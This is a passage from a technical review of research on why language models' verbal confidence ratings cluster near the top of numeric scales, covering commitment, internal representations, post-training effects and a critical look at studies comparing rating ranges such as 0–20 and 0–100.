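Another problem is that the numeric prompt asked for a rating without an answer first. A model that had worked out that the puzzle was unsolvable could reasonably write 5 to show that it was sure of that. The researchers also chose the features for their effect on words such as "might", so a weak effect on digits isn't surprising. The experiment is good causal evidence about wording, but for numeric ratings it mainly shows that the top value was too probable for this intervention to change the model's answer.

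If models default to expressing certainty, their ratings should cluster at whichever end of the scale means "certain", even if that end is 1 rather than 5. Adding more numbers between the endpoints should do little to reduce the clustering unless those numbers draw probability away from the most confident rating. Formats that offer an ordinary way to express doubt should reduce it more.

### Commitment to an answer

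Another possibility, which *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* proposes, is that the rating mostly reflects how ready the model is to stand by its answer rather than whether the answer is correct. Eight models answered questions and rated their confidence. Later, each model saw its answer again and chose whether to give it to a user or withhold it and say "I don't know". The rating step did not mention this later choice.

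The ratings predicted the later choice better than they predicted whether the answer was right. Across 46 combinations of model, dataset, prompt and rating format, the AUROC was on average 0.16 higher for the choice than for correctness. Token probabilities showed no such gap.

A gap like this could arise even if the ratings were the model's real estimates of correctness. Suppose a model withholds every answer it rates below 60. The rating then predicts withholding perfectly, but not correctness, because some answers rated 80 are wrong. The study therefore removed the part of each rating that the answer's token probability could predict. In the four models that answered without step-by-step reasoning, what remained of the phrase ratings still predicted withholding, with a median AUROC of 0.64. For correctness, the median was 0.49, no better than chance.

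This test uses the token probability as a proxy for the model's evidence about the answer. That is reasonable for the models that don't reason before answering, because their token probabilities separated right from wrong answers better than their ratings did. It is less convincing for the four reasoning models, whose ratings did better in four of the seven cases that allowed a comparison.

The study also trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, on Gemma 4 31B's activations just after it answered, before it saw the question about withholding. The probes predicted whether the model would later withhold the answer with an AUROC of 0.94, and whether the answer was correct with an AUROC of 0.66. The signal for withholding was nearly binary, with two separate clusters. The smaller cluster held 15.7% of the answers, close to the 15.3% that the model later withheld.

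A ceiling effect could occur if a model's confidence ratings reflect whether it would stand by an answer. A model that would stand by 85% of its answers would then give high ratings to about 85% of them, whether or not they are right.

Gemma 4's ratings suggest that the response format also contributes to the pile-up. On MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test on which every non-reasoning model got fewer than half the questions right, more than 98% of its numeric ratings were exactly 100. When it rated the same kind of answers with phrases, the ratings varied with its later choices. So the model had an internal signal that the numeric format failed to capture.

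The researcher also tested for a causal link between ratings and choices in Gemma 4. The first step was to find the direction in the model's activations that separated high phrase ratings from low ones, and remove the part it shared with token probability. Pushing the activations toward the low end then made the model withhold more answers, which shows that ratings and choices share some internal mechanisms. This doesn't show that readiness to commit causes the ceiling, and the researcher did not test how training might have produced the link.

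If ratings mainly reflect a model's commitment to its answer, a new scale could spread them out without making them much better at separating right answers from wrong ones. The study offers limited support for this, since the gap between how well ratings predicted the model's choices and how well they predicted correctness did not differ significantly between numerical ratings and phrases.

### What the model represents and what it writes

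A model could work out a confidence rating when the prompt asks for one, or it could form a judgment while answering and look it up later. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) tested both possibilities, mainly in Gemma 3 27B.

Their prompts put the question and answer first, then a line break, then the request for a rating. A model of this kind can only look back at earlier text, so at the line break it can't yet know that a request for confidence is coming. The researchers changed the activations there in several ways:

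- They added a direction associated with high or low confidence, and the later rating rose or fell accordingly.
- They replaced the activations from a high-confidence answer with those from a low-confidence answer to a different question, and the rating fell. Swapping between two high-confidence answers did not have this effect.
- They scrambled the model's access to the answer, which pushed ratings to the lowest level. Restoring the original activations at the line break alone brought back part of the lost confidence.

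The same changes one token later had no effect. Another experiment blocked the model's access to certain parts of the earlier text while it wrote the rating. Blocking the question and answer changed about 10% of ratings, no more than in a control test, while blocking the line break changed about 21%. This evidence favors a stored judgment over one made on request.

The stored judgment is more than a copy of the token probabilities. Six measures based on those probabilities together explained 10% of the variation in ratings, while the activations at the line break explained 38%. (Another analysis in the paper puts the second figure at about 75%.)

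This study explains how a model produces a rating better than it explains why ratings pile up near the top. Gemma 3 used both ends of the scale fairly often, and its AUROC was 0.71. The finding still matters for choosing a scale, because if the model forms its judgment before it sees the scale, changing the scale can only affect how it turns that judgment into a number.

*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (Miao and Ungar, 2026) argues that useful information is lost when a model states its confidence. The study covered three model families with 7 to 8 billion parameters. For each question, the researchers drew 50 answers and recorded how often the model was right. In one model, Qwen2.5-7B, a linear probe on the activations tracked this success rate with a correlation of 0.80, even though the prompt had not mentioned confidence. A second probe predicted the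 confidence the model would write.

The two probes used almost unrelated directions in the activations. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles, was below 0.04 in every layer. This alone is weak evidence, because two random directions among thousands of dimensions are also nearly at right angles. A follow-up compared sets of ten directions for each quantity. The average angle between the sets was 76 to 80 degrees, compared with 79 for random sets, so the overlap was close to chance.

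Strongly pushing Llama-3.1-8B's activations down along the confidence direction lowered its average rating on math problems from 45 to 18, and a strong push up raised it to 86. Using the accuracy probe to decide how far to push the activations for each question cut the calibration error on math problems from 0.149 to 0.037 for Llama and from 0.351 to 0.033 for Mistral-7B. Ratings can therefore be made to follow an internal accuracy signal. But getting that signal took a probe fitted to thousands of graded answers, so the result doesn't show that a better-worded question could do the same.

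The main experiments also differ from ordinary confidence questions because the model rated its chance of solving a problem without solving it. Miao and Ungar report that when one prompt asked for both a solution and a rating, the directions for confidence and accuracy were opposed, with a cosine similarity as low as −0.63. They attribute this to interference from reasoning, but their prompt asked for the rating before the solution, so the model had not yet written any reasoning when it gave the rating.

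In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of the network that push ratings up. They collected wrong answers that two small models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, had rated highly on a scale from 0 to 99, replaced each with the right answer, and selected the cases in which confidence then dropped sharply. Comparing the two versions pointed to a small set of components, mostly in the middle and later layers. Removing the 3,000 most important connections, out of more than 500,000, eliminated 74–79% of the models' preference for high numbers over low ones in these cases.

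These components seem to respond to which answer the model gave, and hardly at all to whether it was right. In a control test on Qwen, the researchers replaced the wrong answer with another plausible wrong answer or with an unrelated phrase of similar length. The preference for high numbers fell by 7.7 and 8.7 points on their measure, compared with 8.5 when the replacement was the correct answer. This fits the commitment explanation. However, they had selected cases in which replacing the answer lowered confidence, so we would expect some fall with any replacement.

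Weakening these components improved calibration a lot. On one set of trivia questions, Qwen's ECE fell from 0.551 to 0.103 and its Brier score from 0.485 to 0.159. But Qwen got only about 20% of those questions right, so a constant rating of 20 would have a Brier score of about 0.16. The intervention therefore mostly removed the general overconfidence. It left the ratings barely more informative than a constant, so they would be little help in separating right answers from wrong ones.

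If the loss happens between the model's internal signal and the number it writes, some response formats should recover more of the signal than others, and those formats should better separate correct answers from incorrect ones. The commitment explanation gives less reason to expect this.

### Training that rewards an assured tone

Developers first train a base model to continue text, then train it to follow instructions and hold a conversation. This post-training often uses a reward model, a second network that scores replies according to what people preferred. If people prefer replies that sound sure, the language model will learn to sound sure. Leng and colleagues found in 2025 that reward models often favor confident replies, whether or not they are correct, according to the summary in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense,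 2026).

Comparing base models with their tuned versions is the most direct test available. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe, 2026) compares three such pairs on three multiple-choice tests: grade-school science (ARC-Easy), academic and professional knowledge (MMLU) and common sense (CommonsenseQA). Each model chose an answer and then gave the probability that the answer was right. The table gives the base model's figure first and the tuned model's second.

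| Model and test | Accuracy (%) | Mean rating (%) | ECE of ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, ARC-Easy | 80.6 → 81.6 | 49.6 → 60.4 | 0.353 → 0.228 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MMLU | 71.8 → 71.7 | 59.8 → 68.7 | 0.408 → 0.298 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, CommonsenseQA | 85.2 → 82.5 | 27.4 → 39.0 | 0.591 → 0.470 |
| Mistral-7B, ARC-Easy | 80.1 → 83.4 | 76.6 → 93.8 | 0.108 → 0.119 |
| Mistral-7B, MMLU | 59.6 → 59.7 | 84.9 → 91.5 | 0.366 → 0.354 |
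| Mistral-7B, CommonsenseQA | 57.4 → 69.2 | 47.9 → 92.2 | 0.249 → 0.276 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ARC-Easy | 82.2 → 82.2 | 49.2 → 90.4 | 0.330 → 0.085 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU | 64.1 → 68.4 | 48.2 → 91.8 | 0.166 → 0.237 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, CommonsenseQA | 70.8 → 75.9 | 46.8 → 91.1 | 0.240 → 0.159 |

Tuning raised the mean confidence rating in all nine comparisons, usually by much more than it raised accuracy. The tuned Llama model's mean rating was 90–92% on every test, even though its accuracy ranged from 68% to 82%. These averages are consistent with a ceiling effect. But the tuned Qwen model's mean rating was still only 39% on common-sense questions, although it got 82.5% of them right, and Mistral was already overconfident on MMLU before tuning.

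The ratings were better calibrated after tuning in six of the nine comparisons, because several base models' ratings had been far too low. Those base ratings may not mean much, since a base model hasn't been specifically trained to answer a request for a number. The paper reports neither AUROC nor the spread of individual ratings, so we can't tell from it whether tuning made the ratings worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.

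Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues reached a less favorable result with six pairs of models, including the same Llama-3.1-8B pair. In all six, the calibration error of percentage ratings was higher after tuning. For Qwen3 30B, it rose from 0.404 to 0.584, and to 0.676 when the question was also put in the tuned model's usual chat format. Chat format made calibration worse in most pairs, but tuning also worsened it substantially without chat format. They also found that models are more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer from a user.

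The two papers' results differ partly because the models rated different things. Proskurina and colleagues asked only about the chosen answer. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked about all four options in turn, three of which are always wrong. High ratings for everything can look well calibrated when most of the rated answers are right, but they produce a large calibration error when three quarters are wrong. A model that rated every option at 96 would have an ECE of 0.71, the same as the tuned Gemma 3 4B.

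Tuning also affects a model's unstated confidence, as measured by its token probabilities. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) examined these probabilities on 22,267 factual questions. Base models made high-confidence errors on at most 0.5% of the questions, and post-training greatly increased the number of such errors. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that in tuned models both token probabilities and written ratings bunch near the top. The correlation between the two was almost exactly zero in tuned models and weakly positive in base models. These effects on token probabilities suggest that post-training changes more than the model's tone.

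Developers make each tuned model from its base model, so these comparisons are fairly good evidence that post-training as a whole raises ratings. The evidence that rewarding models for sounding sure causes the increase is much weaker, because post-training includes several stages and many kinds of data, and none of these comparisons separates them. A convincing test would measure the full distribution of ratings after each stage, and again after training with a reward that ignores tone.

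If an assured tone causes scores to crowd near the top, the crowding should appear on every scale with a confident end, including verbal scales. It should shrink when the prompt makes doubt the more acceptable reply, and be weaker in base models on every scale.

### Which explanations can be true together

Most of these explanations describe different steps, so more than one could be true. Habits of text could explain why a model writes 95 and not 94, while post-training could explain why it writes 95 and not 55. Mazzaccara and colleagues examined only a tuned model, so the default toward certainty may also come from post-training. Zhao and colleagues raise the same possibility for the components they found.

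Explanations differ on what the rating measures. On Miao and Ungar's view, it is a poor measure of how likely the answer is to be right, and the remedy is to fix the last step. In the commitment account, it is a fairly good measure of the model's willingness to stand by its answer. The finding by Kumaran and colleagues that models form a detailed judgment early fits both views, because that judgment could be about either of these. A better scale can help if the first view is right, but if the second is right, it may mostly measure the model's willingness to stand by its answer more finely.

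The causal evidence is strongest for the internal machinery. Three separate groups changed activations and saw the written ratings, or the model's preference for high numbers, move as they predicted. The causal evidence for the default toward certainty covers words and abstention but hardly any numbers. The causal evidence for commitment is about the decision to withhold an answer, and the link to the ratings themselves is mostly correlational. The evidence for habits of text is only correlational.

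None of these experiments varied the scale while holding the answers fixed and measuring the internal signal, which would be needed to separate the explanations. An easy first step would be to reverse the scale, so that high numbers mean "uncertain". If the scores still clustered at the high numbers, habits learned from text would be the more likely cause. If they moved to the low numbers, the model would be following the meaning of the scale, as expected under the other four explanations.

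## Choosing a numeric range

Changing the endpoints of the scale, for example from 0–100 to 0–20, is the easiest way to modify a confidence question, and it adds nothing to the cost of a reply. Most of the evidence on whether it helps comes from a study by Dai and Wang, which first appeared in March 2026 as *Rescaling Confidence*. They recommend 0–20. That advice may be right, but the study's figures support it less well than they seem to.

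### Thirteen ranges, one prompt

Dai and Wang put the same questions to six models under 13 different ranges. The models were GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro, two LLaMA 4 models from Meta and two Qwen3 models from Alibaba. The questions were 1,000 from MMLU, all 1,319 test problems from GSM8K, and 817 from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. The prompts differed only in the two endpoints of the scale, which always meant no confidence and absolute certainty:

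- Five ranges start at 0 and end at 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100.
- Three end at 100 but start at 20, 40 or 60.
- Five have irregular endpoints: 0–73, 7–79, 14–86, 3–38 and 0–97.

To compare ratings from different ranges, they rescaled each rating $c$ from a range with lower end $l$ and upper end $u$:

$$\hat c=\frac{c-l}{u-l}$$

A 17 on 0–20 becomes 0.85, and a 90 on 60–100 becomes 0.75.

They then counted a rating as "high" if its rescaled value was above a cutoff of 0.9 or 0.95, and calculated type 2 d′ from the shares of right and wrong answers with high ratings. Their main measure is type 2 d′ divided by d′ for the task itself, and higher values are better. The paper calls this ratio the M-ratio, but its numerator is not standard meta-d′, so "efficiency ratio" is a safer name.

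### The number of points

The later version of the paper adds a seventh model, the older and smaller Llama-3-8B, to the test of scale length. The table gives each model's efficiency ratio, averaged over the three sets of questions.

| Model | 0–5 | 0–10 | 0–20 | 0–50 | 0–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
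| LLaMA-4-Maverick | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| LLaMA-4-Scout | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Mean | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.76 |

The 0–20 scale ranked first for every model, and 0–5 ranked last. The 0–10, 0–50 and 0–100 scales were nearly tied on average. Each model's accuracy varied by less than one percentage point across the five scales, so the range barely affected how well the models answered.

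The shorter scale also spread the ratings over more values. On MMLU, the entropy of GPT-5.2's ratings rose from 1.48 bits on 0–100 to 2.85 bits on 0–20, equivalent to going from about three equally common values to about seven. For LLaMA-4-Maverick, it rose from 1.95 to 3.02 bits. Using random sampling instead of greedy decoding raised the entropy far less. GPT-5.2's ratings on 0–100 reached only 1.72 bits at the highest temperature tested.

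Calibration also improved. For each of the six main models, ECE was 0.02 to 0.04 lower on the 0–20 scale than on the 0–100 scale. Most of this gain may come from the way ECE groups the answers. Dai and Wang found that switching from 0–100 to 0–20 lowered GPT-5.2's ECE on MMLU from 0.082 to 0.054 with ten ranges of equal width, but only from 0.051 to 0.048 with ten groups containing equal numbers of answers. LLaMA-4-Maverick's gain shrank in the same way, from 0.033 to 0.003.

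### Raised floors and odd endpoints

Models hardly use the lower half of a 0–100 scale, but raising the floor to remove it made the ratings cluster more closely instead of spreading out over the remaining range. The table shows efficiency ratios for the raised floors and for three of the irregular ranges.

| Model | 0–100 | 20–100 | 40–100 | 60–100 | 0–73 | 3–38 | 0–97 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
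| GPT-5.2 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.90 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.72 |
| LLaMA-4-Maverick | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| LLaMA-4-Scout | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.74 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.76 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.60 |

Starting the scale at 20 made little difference, but starting it at 60 was bad for every model. On 0–100, the middle 90% of GPT-5.2's ratings covered about 12 points. On 60–100, they covered about three points, or 7% of the range. If the model had given the same ratings on both scales, they would have covered nearly a third of the 60–100 range. The middle 90% of Qwen3-30B's ratings covered little more than one point on 60–100. The higher minimum therefore made ratings cluster more tightly near the top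 of the scale.

The irregular ranges test whether models simply repeat percentages that are common in text. If they did, they would often answer 90 or 95 even on a scale that stops at 73. Depending on the model, only 1.8% to 5.8% of ratings on the 0–73 scale were clearly out of range, which the paper defines as missing the range by more than 5% of its width. Multiples of five still made up 71–83% of ratings on this scale, although they are only a fifth of the permitted numbers. This fits the idea that the numbers common in text explain why ratings are round but not why they are high.

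A test with a reversed scale supports the same conclusion. Dai and Wang told GPT-5.2 that the lowest number meant certainty and the highest meant no confidence. If the model had kept giving high numbers to the answers it was surest of, its ratings would have ranked right answers below wrong ones. The efficiency ratio on MMLU fell only from 0.94 to 0.91 on the 0–100 scale, and from 0.97 to 0.94 on the 0–20 scale. The ratings evidently followed the stated meaning of the scale, at least for this model on this test.

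The narrow 3–38 range caused the most problems. Between 8.6% and 21.2% of ratings fell clearly outside it, compared with 0.1% or less for the 0–100 range. The harm from having to discard or re-request one rating in ten outweighs any benefit an unfamiliar scale could bring.

On 0–97, every model's ratio was exactly 0.02 lower than on 0–100. Dai and Wang conclude that 100 is an especially strong anchor. But if losing 100 had caused the drop, the ratio should have fallen more for Gemini, which wrote 100 on two thirds of the questions, than for LLaMA-4-Maverick, which favored 90. The definition of "out of range" also includes a margin, so a model could have kept writing 100 on this scale without the paper counting it as a violation.

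### The probabilities behind the numbers

Dai and Wang also analyzed token probabilities on a 0–20 scale in two open models. Multiples of five accounted for 67.3% of the combined probability of the five most likely tokens in LLaMA-4-Maverick and 69.8% in Qwen3-235B, down from 92.4% and 94.1% on a 0–100 scale, which left a larger share for numbers such as 17 and 18.

On a 0–20 scale, the only multiples of five are 0, 5, 10, 15 and 20, which correspond to 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%. GPT-5.2 gave one of these values on 61% of MMLU questions, compared with 24% if it had used all 21 values equally. The tendency to give round numbers was weaker on this scale but persisted, and here it favors steps of 25 percentage points.

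Dai and Wang take the token probabilities as evidence that the frequency of numbers in training text drives discretization. The probabilities show that the preference for certain numbers exists before the software picks a token, but the study did not measure how often those numbers occur in training text, so it can't establish where the preference came from. The probabilities are also bound to resemble the printed ratings, because greedy decoding always prints the most probable token.

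### What the gain on 0–20 could be

The 0–20 scale is coarser than 0–100, so finer resolution does not explain its better score. Its 21 values match the multiples of five from 0 to 100 one for one, with 19 corresponding to 95, 18 to 90, and so on. On the 0–100 scale, GPT-5.2 wrote a multiple of five 94% of the time, and the other five models did so 89–97% of the time.

The gain, if it is real, must therefore come from how the models choose among the same levels. Perhaps 17 out of 20 is a less familiar way to express confidence than 85%, so a model that would write 95% by default has to choose its rating afresh. The doubled entropy fits this explanation, but the result for 0–50 fits it less well, because 43 out of 50 is no more familiar than 17 out of 20 and yet 0–50 did no better than 0–100. A simple experiment could separate the effect of the numbers from that of the levels by comparing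 0–20 with a scale that permits only 0, 5, 10 and so on up to 100, which has the same 21 levels written differently.

### Cutoffs that shift with the range

A fixed cutoff on the rescaled ratings does not treat all the ranges alike. These are the ratings that count as high on seven of them:

| Range | Above 0.9 | Above 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 5 | 5 |
| 0–10 | 10 | 10 |
| 0–20 | 19, 20 | 20 |
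| 0–50 | 46 to 50 | 48 to 50 |
| 0–100 | 91 to 100 | 96 to 100 |
| 60–100 | 97 to 100 | 99, 100 |
| 0–97 | 88 to 97 | 93 to 97 |

On 0–10, only a 10 counts as high confidence, and a 9 counts as low, the same as a 0. This may partly explain the poor results for 0–5 and 0–10. On 0–97, ratings count as high more easily than on 0–100. With the 0.9 cutoff, a 90 is low on 0–100 but high on 0–97, and the same is true of a 95 with the 0.95 cutoff. Those are the favorite ratings of four of the six models, so the small, uniform drop on 0–97 could come from the cutoff. On 60–100, a 95 counts as low with either cutoff.

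The cutoffs for 0–20 and 0–100 correspond fairly well if the model rescales its ratings proportionally. If it doesn't, type 2 d′ can change even when the ratings separate correct from incorrect answers equally well. The model in the earlier example rated 250 answers 100, 600 answers 95 and 150 answers 90, with accuracies of 96%, 85% and 60%. With a cutoff of 0.9, its type 2 d′ is 0.92. If it rated the same three groups 20, 18 and 17 on 0–20, only the 20s would count as high, and type 2 d′ would be 0.95. The order of the answers would be the same, so the AUROC would still be 0.70 and a developer could filter exactly the same answers. Dai and Wang found an average gain in type 2 d′ of 0.08, so an artifact of this kind could account for a good part of it.

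AUROC needs no cutoff and would have answered the question, but the paper reports it only for the 0–100 range. The paper also reports one efficiency ratio for each model and range, rather than a separate ratio for each of the two cutoffs.

### A denominator that moves

The efficiency ratio can also rise because its denominator, d′, falls. *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models* (2026) sets out the standard ratio, in which d′ reflects task performance and so should not depend on the confidence scale. However, Dai and Wang describe d′ as the ability to tell correct answers from incorrect ones, which is already a judgment about confidence.

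Dividing each model's type 2 d′ by its efficiency ratio gives the ratio's denominator. On the 0–100 scale, the denominator is between 1.92 and 2.01 for all seven models, although the six main models' accuracy ranges from 68% to 81%. A measure of task performance would be clearly higher for the more accurate models. For LLaMA-4-Scout, the denominator also falls from 2.00 on 0–100 to 1.87 on 0–20, while the model's accuracy rises slightly. Its efficiency ratio therefore rises by 9%, although its type 2 d′ rises by only 2%, from 1.52 to 1.55. On 0–10, the model has a higher ratio than on 0–100 even though its type 2 d′ is lower.

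On type 2 d′ alone, 0–20 still scores highest for every model, with a mean of 1.59, but 0–10 (1.45) falls behind 0–100 (1.51). Even with a correct denominator, some doubt about the ratio would remain, because a new range can easily shift a respondent's general level of confidence. Servajean and Servajean note that recent work has challenged the view that the standard ratio is independent of that level.

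### Figures that don't fit together

Several of the published numbers are hard to reconcile with each other or with other research. GPT-5.2's reported accuracy on GSM8K is 78% when it is prompted to solve the problem step by step, but Xiong and colleagues measured 93.6% for GPT-4 on the same test in 2023. A model released years later is very unlikely to do so much worse at grade-school math. More likely, the scoring program failed to recognize many right answers. If GPT-5.2 was really right about 95% of the time, roughly three quarters of the answers that the study treats as wrong were right. These scoring errors might affect every range equally and leave the ranking unchanged, but the ratios for GSM8K would then be weak evidence about confidence.

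The overall accuracies don't match the accuracies for each dataset either. Qwen3-30B was right on 72% of the MMLU questions, 62% of the GSM8K problems and 58% of the TruthfulQA questions. Those average 64%, but the overall table lists 68%.

Gemini's type 2 d′ of 1.42 on the 0–100 scale is harder to explain. Gemini rated about 60% of its wrong answers 100, and these count as high with either cutoff. To reach 1.42, at least 95% of its right answers would also have to count as high, and none of its other wrong answers could. Gemini would therefore have had to make no errors among the answers it rated just below 100, even though it was wrong on a fifth of those it rated 100.

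For GPT-5.2, the advantage of 0–20 over 0–100 is 0.03 in seven settings: on MMLU, GSM8K and TruthfulQA, at two higher temperatures, with a prompt that casts the model as a forecaster, and with the reversed scale. GPT-5.2 made only about 150 errors on MMLU, so chance alone could easily move a single efficiency ratio by 0.05. Asking the same questions on both scales cancels some of that noise, but an identical gain in all seven settings is still surprising. This consistency is not strong evidence of robustness until someone repeats the experiment and releases the individual ratings.

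### Other tests of numeric ranges

Merdjanovska and colleagues compared 0–9 and 0–100 confidence scales on nearly 18,000 classification items from four datasets. They measured the area under the accuracy-rejection curve (AUARC), calculated stepwise.

| Model and score | 0–100 | 0–9 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, single rating | 0.713 | 0.716 |
| Qwen3-32B, mean of four ratings | 0.734 | 0.728 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, single rating | 0.771 | 0.773 |
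| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, mean of four ratings | 0.790 | 0.788 |

Removing nine tenths of the permitted values made almost no difference to single ratings. On the 0–100 scale, the five most common values already made up 92% of Qwen's ratings and 96% of Claude's, so the shorter scale lost little detail. On the movie reviews in SST-2, most of Qwen's ratings on the short scale were 8 or 9. When the researchers averaged four sampled ratings, 0–100 did very slightly better, perhaps because averages of finer numbers are less likely to tie.

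This agrees with the near tie between 0–10 and 0–100 in Dai and Wang's efficiency ratios. Merdjanovska and colleagues did not test 0–20, so their result doesn't contradict Dai and Wang's claim about that scale. But it makes a special advantage at 20 harder to explain, since scales with far fewer and far more values give the same results.

*I-CALM* (2026), a study of when models should decline to answer, tested the 0–20 claim directly, using GPT-4o mini on the PopQA question set. The Brier score and ECE hardly changed between 0–100 and 0–20. The Brier score reflects both discrimination and calibration, so a large improvement in either should have been visible. The ratings correlated slightly more strongly with the answers' token probabilities on 0–20 (0.59) than on 0–100 (0.55). A test of one small model on one dataset can't rule out a gain as modest as the one Dai and Wang report.

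Some designers ask for a decimal between 0 and 1 because that is how a program will use the number. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) compared this range with 0–100 in four models based on Llama, which had to decide which of two replies was better and rate their confidence in the verdict. It measured calibration error with the Kuiper statistic, which does not require sorting answers into groups. Each model used both ranges with two versions of the prompt, and 0–100 had the lower error in six of the eight comparisons. For the models with 8 billion parameters, it had the lower error in all four, including one where the error was 0.143 with 0–100 and 0.188 with 0–1. The models with 70 billion parameters split evenly, with small differences. The comparison measured only calibration, not how well each range separates right verdicts from wrong ones.

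In an older and broader study, *On Verbalized Confidence Scores for LLMs*, Yang, Tsai and Yamada (2024) tested 11 models on ten datasets with 17 prompts. Four of the prompts differed only in the response scale: a percentage, a decimal, a letter from A to E, or a phrase from "very low" to "very high". The improvements they highlight came from other changes to the prompt. Small models did best when the prompt asked for the probability that the answer was correct instead of a confidence score, and large models did best when it also included a fuller description and examples.

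Their study also helps explain why Tian and colleagues found written confidence well calibrated while Xiong and colleagues found it poorly calibrated. When Yang and colleagues ran both papers' prompts on the same models, Tian's prompt gave better calibration, particularly for large models. Models had to give a probability from 0.0 to 1.0 under Tian's prompt and a confidence from 0 to 100 under Xiong's. The rest of the wording differed too, so the comparison can't show whether the range caused the difference in calibration. A fair test of a range must keep every other word the same.

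### Spread is not information

Yang and colleagues judged scales partly by how many distinct values the models used and how widely the ratings varied. The doubled entropy on 0–20 is a result of the same kind. More variety looks like a cure for the ceiling, but it helps only if the new distinctions correspond to differences in accuracy. A standard decomposition of the Brier score, which they also use, makes this precise:

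$$\mathrm{Brier}=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[(C-A)^2\big]}_{\text{calibration}}-\underbrace{\mathrm{Var}(A)}_{\text{resolution}}+\underbrace{a(1-a)}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

Here $C$ is the rating as a fraction, $A$ is the accuracy of the answers with that rating, and $a$ is the overall accuracy. Resolution measures how much accuracy varies across ratings. It doesn't depend on which numbers the model uses as labels.

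The model with ratings of 100, 95 and 90 has a calibration term of 0.020, a resolution of 0.012 and an uncertainty of 0.134, which give its Brier score of 0.142. If it wrote 100, 70 and 20 for the same three groups, its ratings would vary far more, but the resolution would still be 0.012. If it split the 600 answers in the middle group at random between two ratings, the entropy would rise from 1.35 to 1.95 bits without improving resolution. Entropy therefore doesn't show whether any new distinctions in the ratings on 0–20 are real or random.

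### Scales for people and scales for models

Advice on rating scales often comes from research on people. Dai and Wang cite Preston and Colman (2000) and Lozano and colleagues (2008) for the view that five to seven categories suit human respondents best. For language models, Dai and Wang found that 21 categories worked best and a six-point scale worked worst. They suggest that effort and fatigue limit how many categories people can handle, while models have other constraints.

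Research on people also often uses a different measure, the reliability of the ratings, for instance whether different people agree. In *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (2026), annotators labeled how certain people sounded in online discussions of moral dilemmas. They agreed more on a four-point scale than on a five-point one, with a Krippendorff's α (a measure of agreement that is 1 when agreement is perfect) of 0.69 against 0.58. Reliability is useful to know when people do the rating, but it isn't enough for a model's confidence ratings, because a model that always writes 95 is perfectly reliable in this sense even though its ratings don't distinguish its errors from its correct answers.

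The best range was different again when models were used as graders. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six models and twelve graduate students score 150 items on 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100 scales. The models' average scores were closest to the students' on the 0–5 scale and furthest from them on the 0–10 scale. The number of available values can't explain the difference, because fractions were allowed on every scale. The best scale also varied by type of item. These scores measured qualities such as helpfulness, not confidence in an answer, and agreeing with people is a different goal from separating right answers from wrong ones. Still, the results show that a range that works well for one kind of rating may not work for another.

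### Picking a range

The evidence is clearest against scales that start at 40 or 60, which do not spread out the ratings, and scales with irregular endpoints, which produce invalid replies. Neither finding depends on the doubtful efficiency ratios. There is also little reason to use a six-point scale for a single rating, although the evidence against it is weaker because of the cutoff problem.

The choice among 0–10, 0–20 and 0–100 probably matters less than Dai and Wang's paper implies. A 0–100 scale is a reasonable default when users will see the number, since they will read it as a percentage, or when the system averages several ratings. A 0–20 scale is worth trying because it takes no extra effort and may spread the ratings out. For smaller models, whole numbers look safer than decimals.

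A designer can test two ranges by giving the model the same pilot questions with each and comparing AUROC. With about 1,000 questions, a difference of 0.01 or 0.02 could easily be due to chance. Resampling the questions many times and recalculating the difference each time gives an interval of plausible values. The designer can also compare the accuracy of the remaining answers after rejecting the same share under each range, because the same cutoff can mean different things on different scales.

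Any existing threshold needs to be reset after a change of range. If a system accepts answers rated 95 or more out of 100, changing the threshold to 19 out of 20 assumes that the model scales its ratings in proportion. The jump in entropy suggests that it doesn't, so the share of answers sent to a reviewer could change sharply.

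## Using words instead of numbers

A model can also rate its confidence by choosing a phrase, such as "Likely" or "Almost certain". This removes the round numbers that ratings tend to cluster on and gives the model an ordinary way to express doubt. In the puzzles that Mazzaccara and colleagues gave Qwen3-4B, free wording led to far fewer false claims of certainty than a scale from 1 to 5. But a program can't compare "Likely" with a threshold of 0.8 until someone decides which number "Likely" stands for. That mapping affects the measured calibration and sometimes the discrimination.

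### Three ways to collect a phrase

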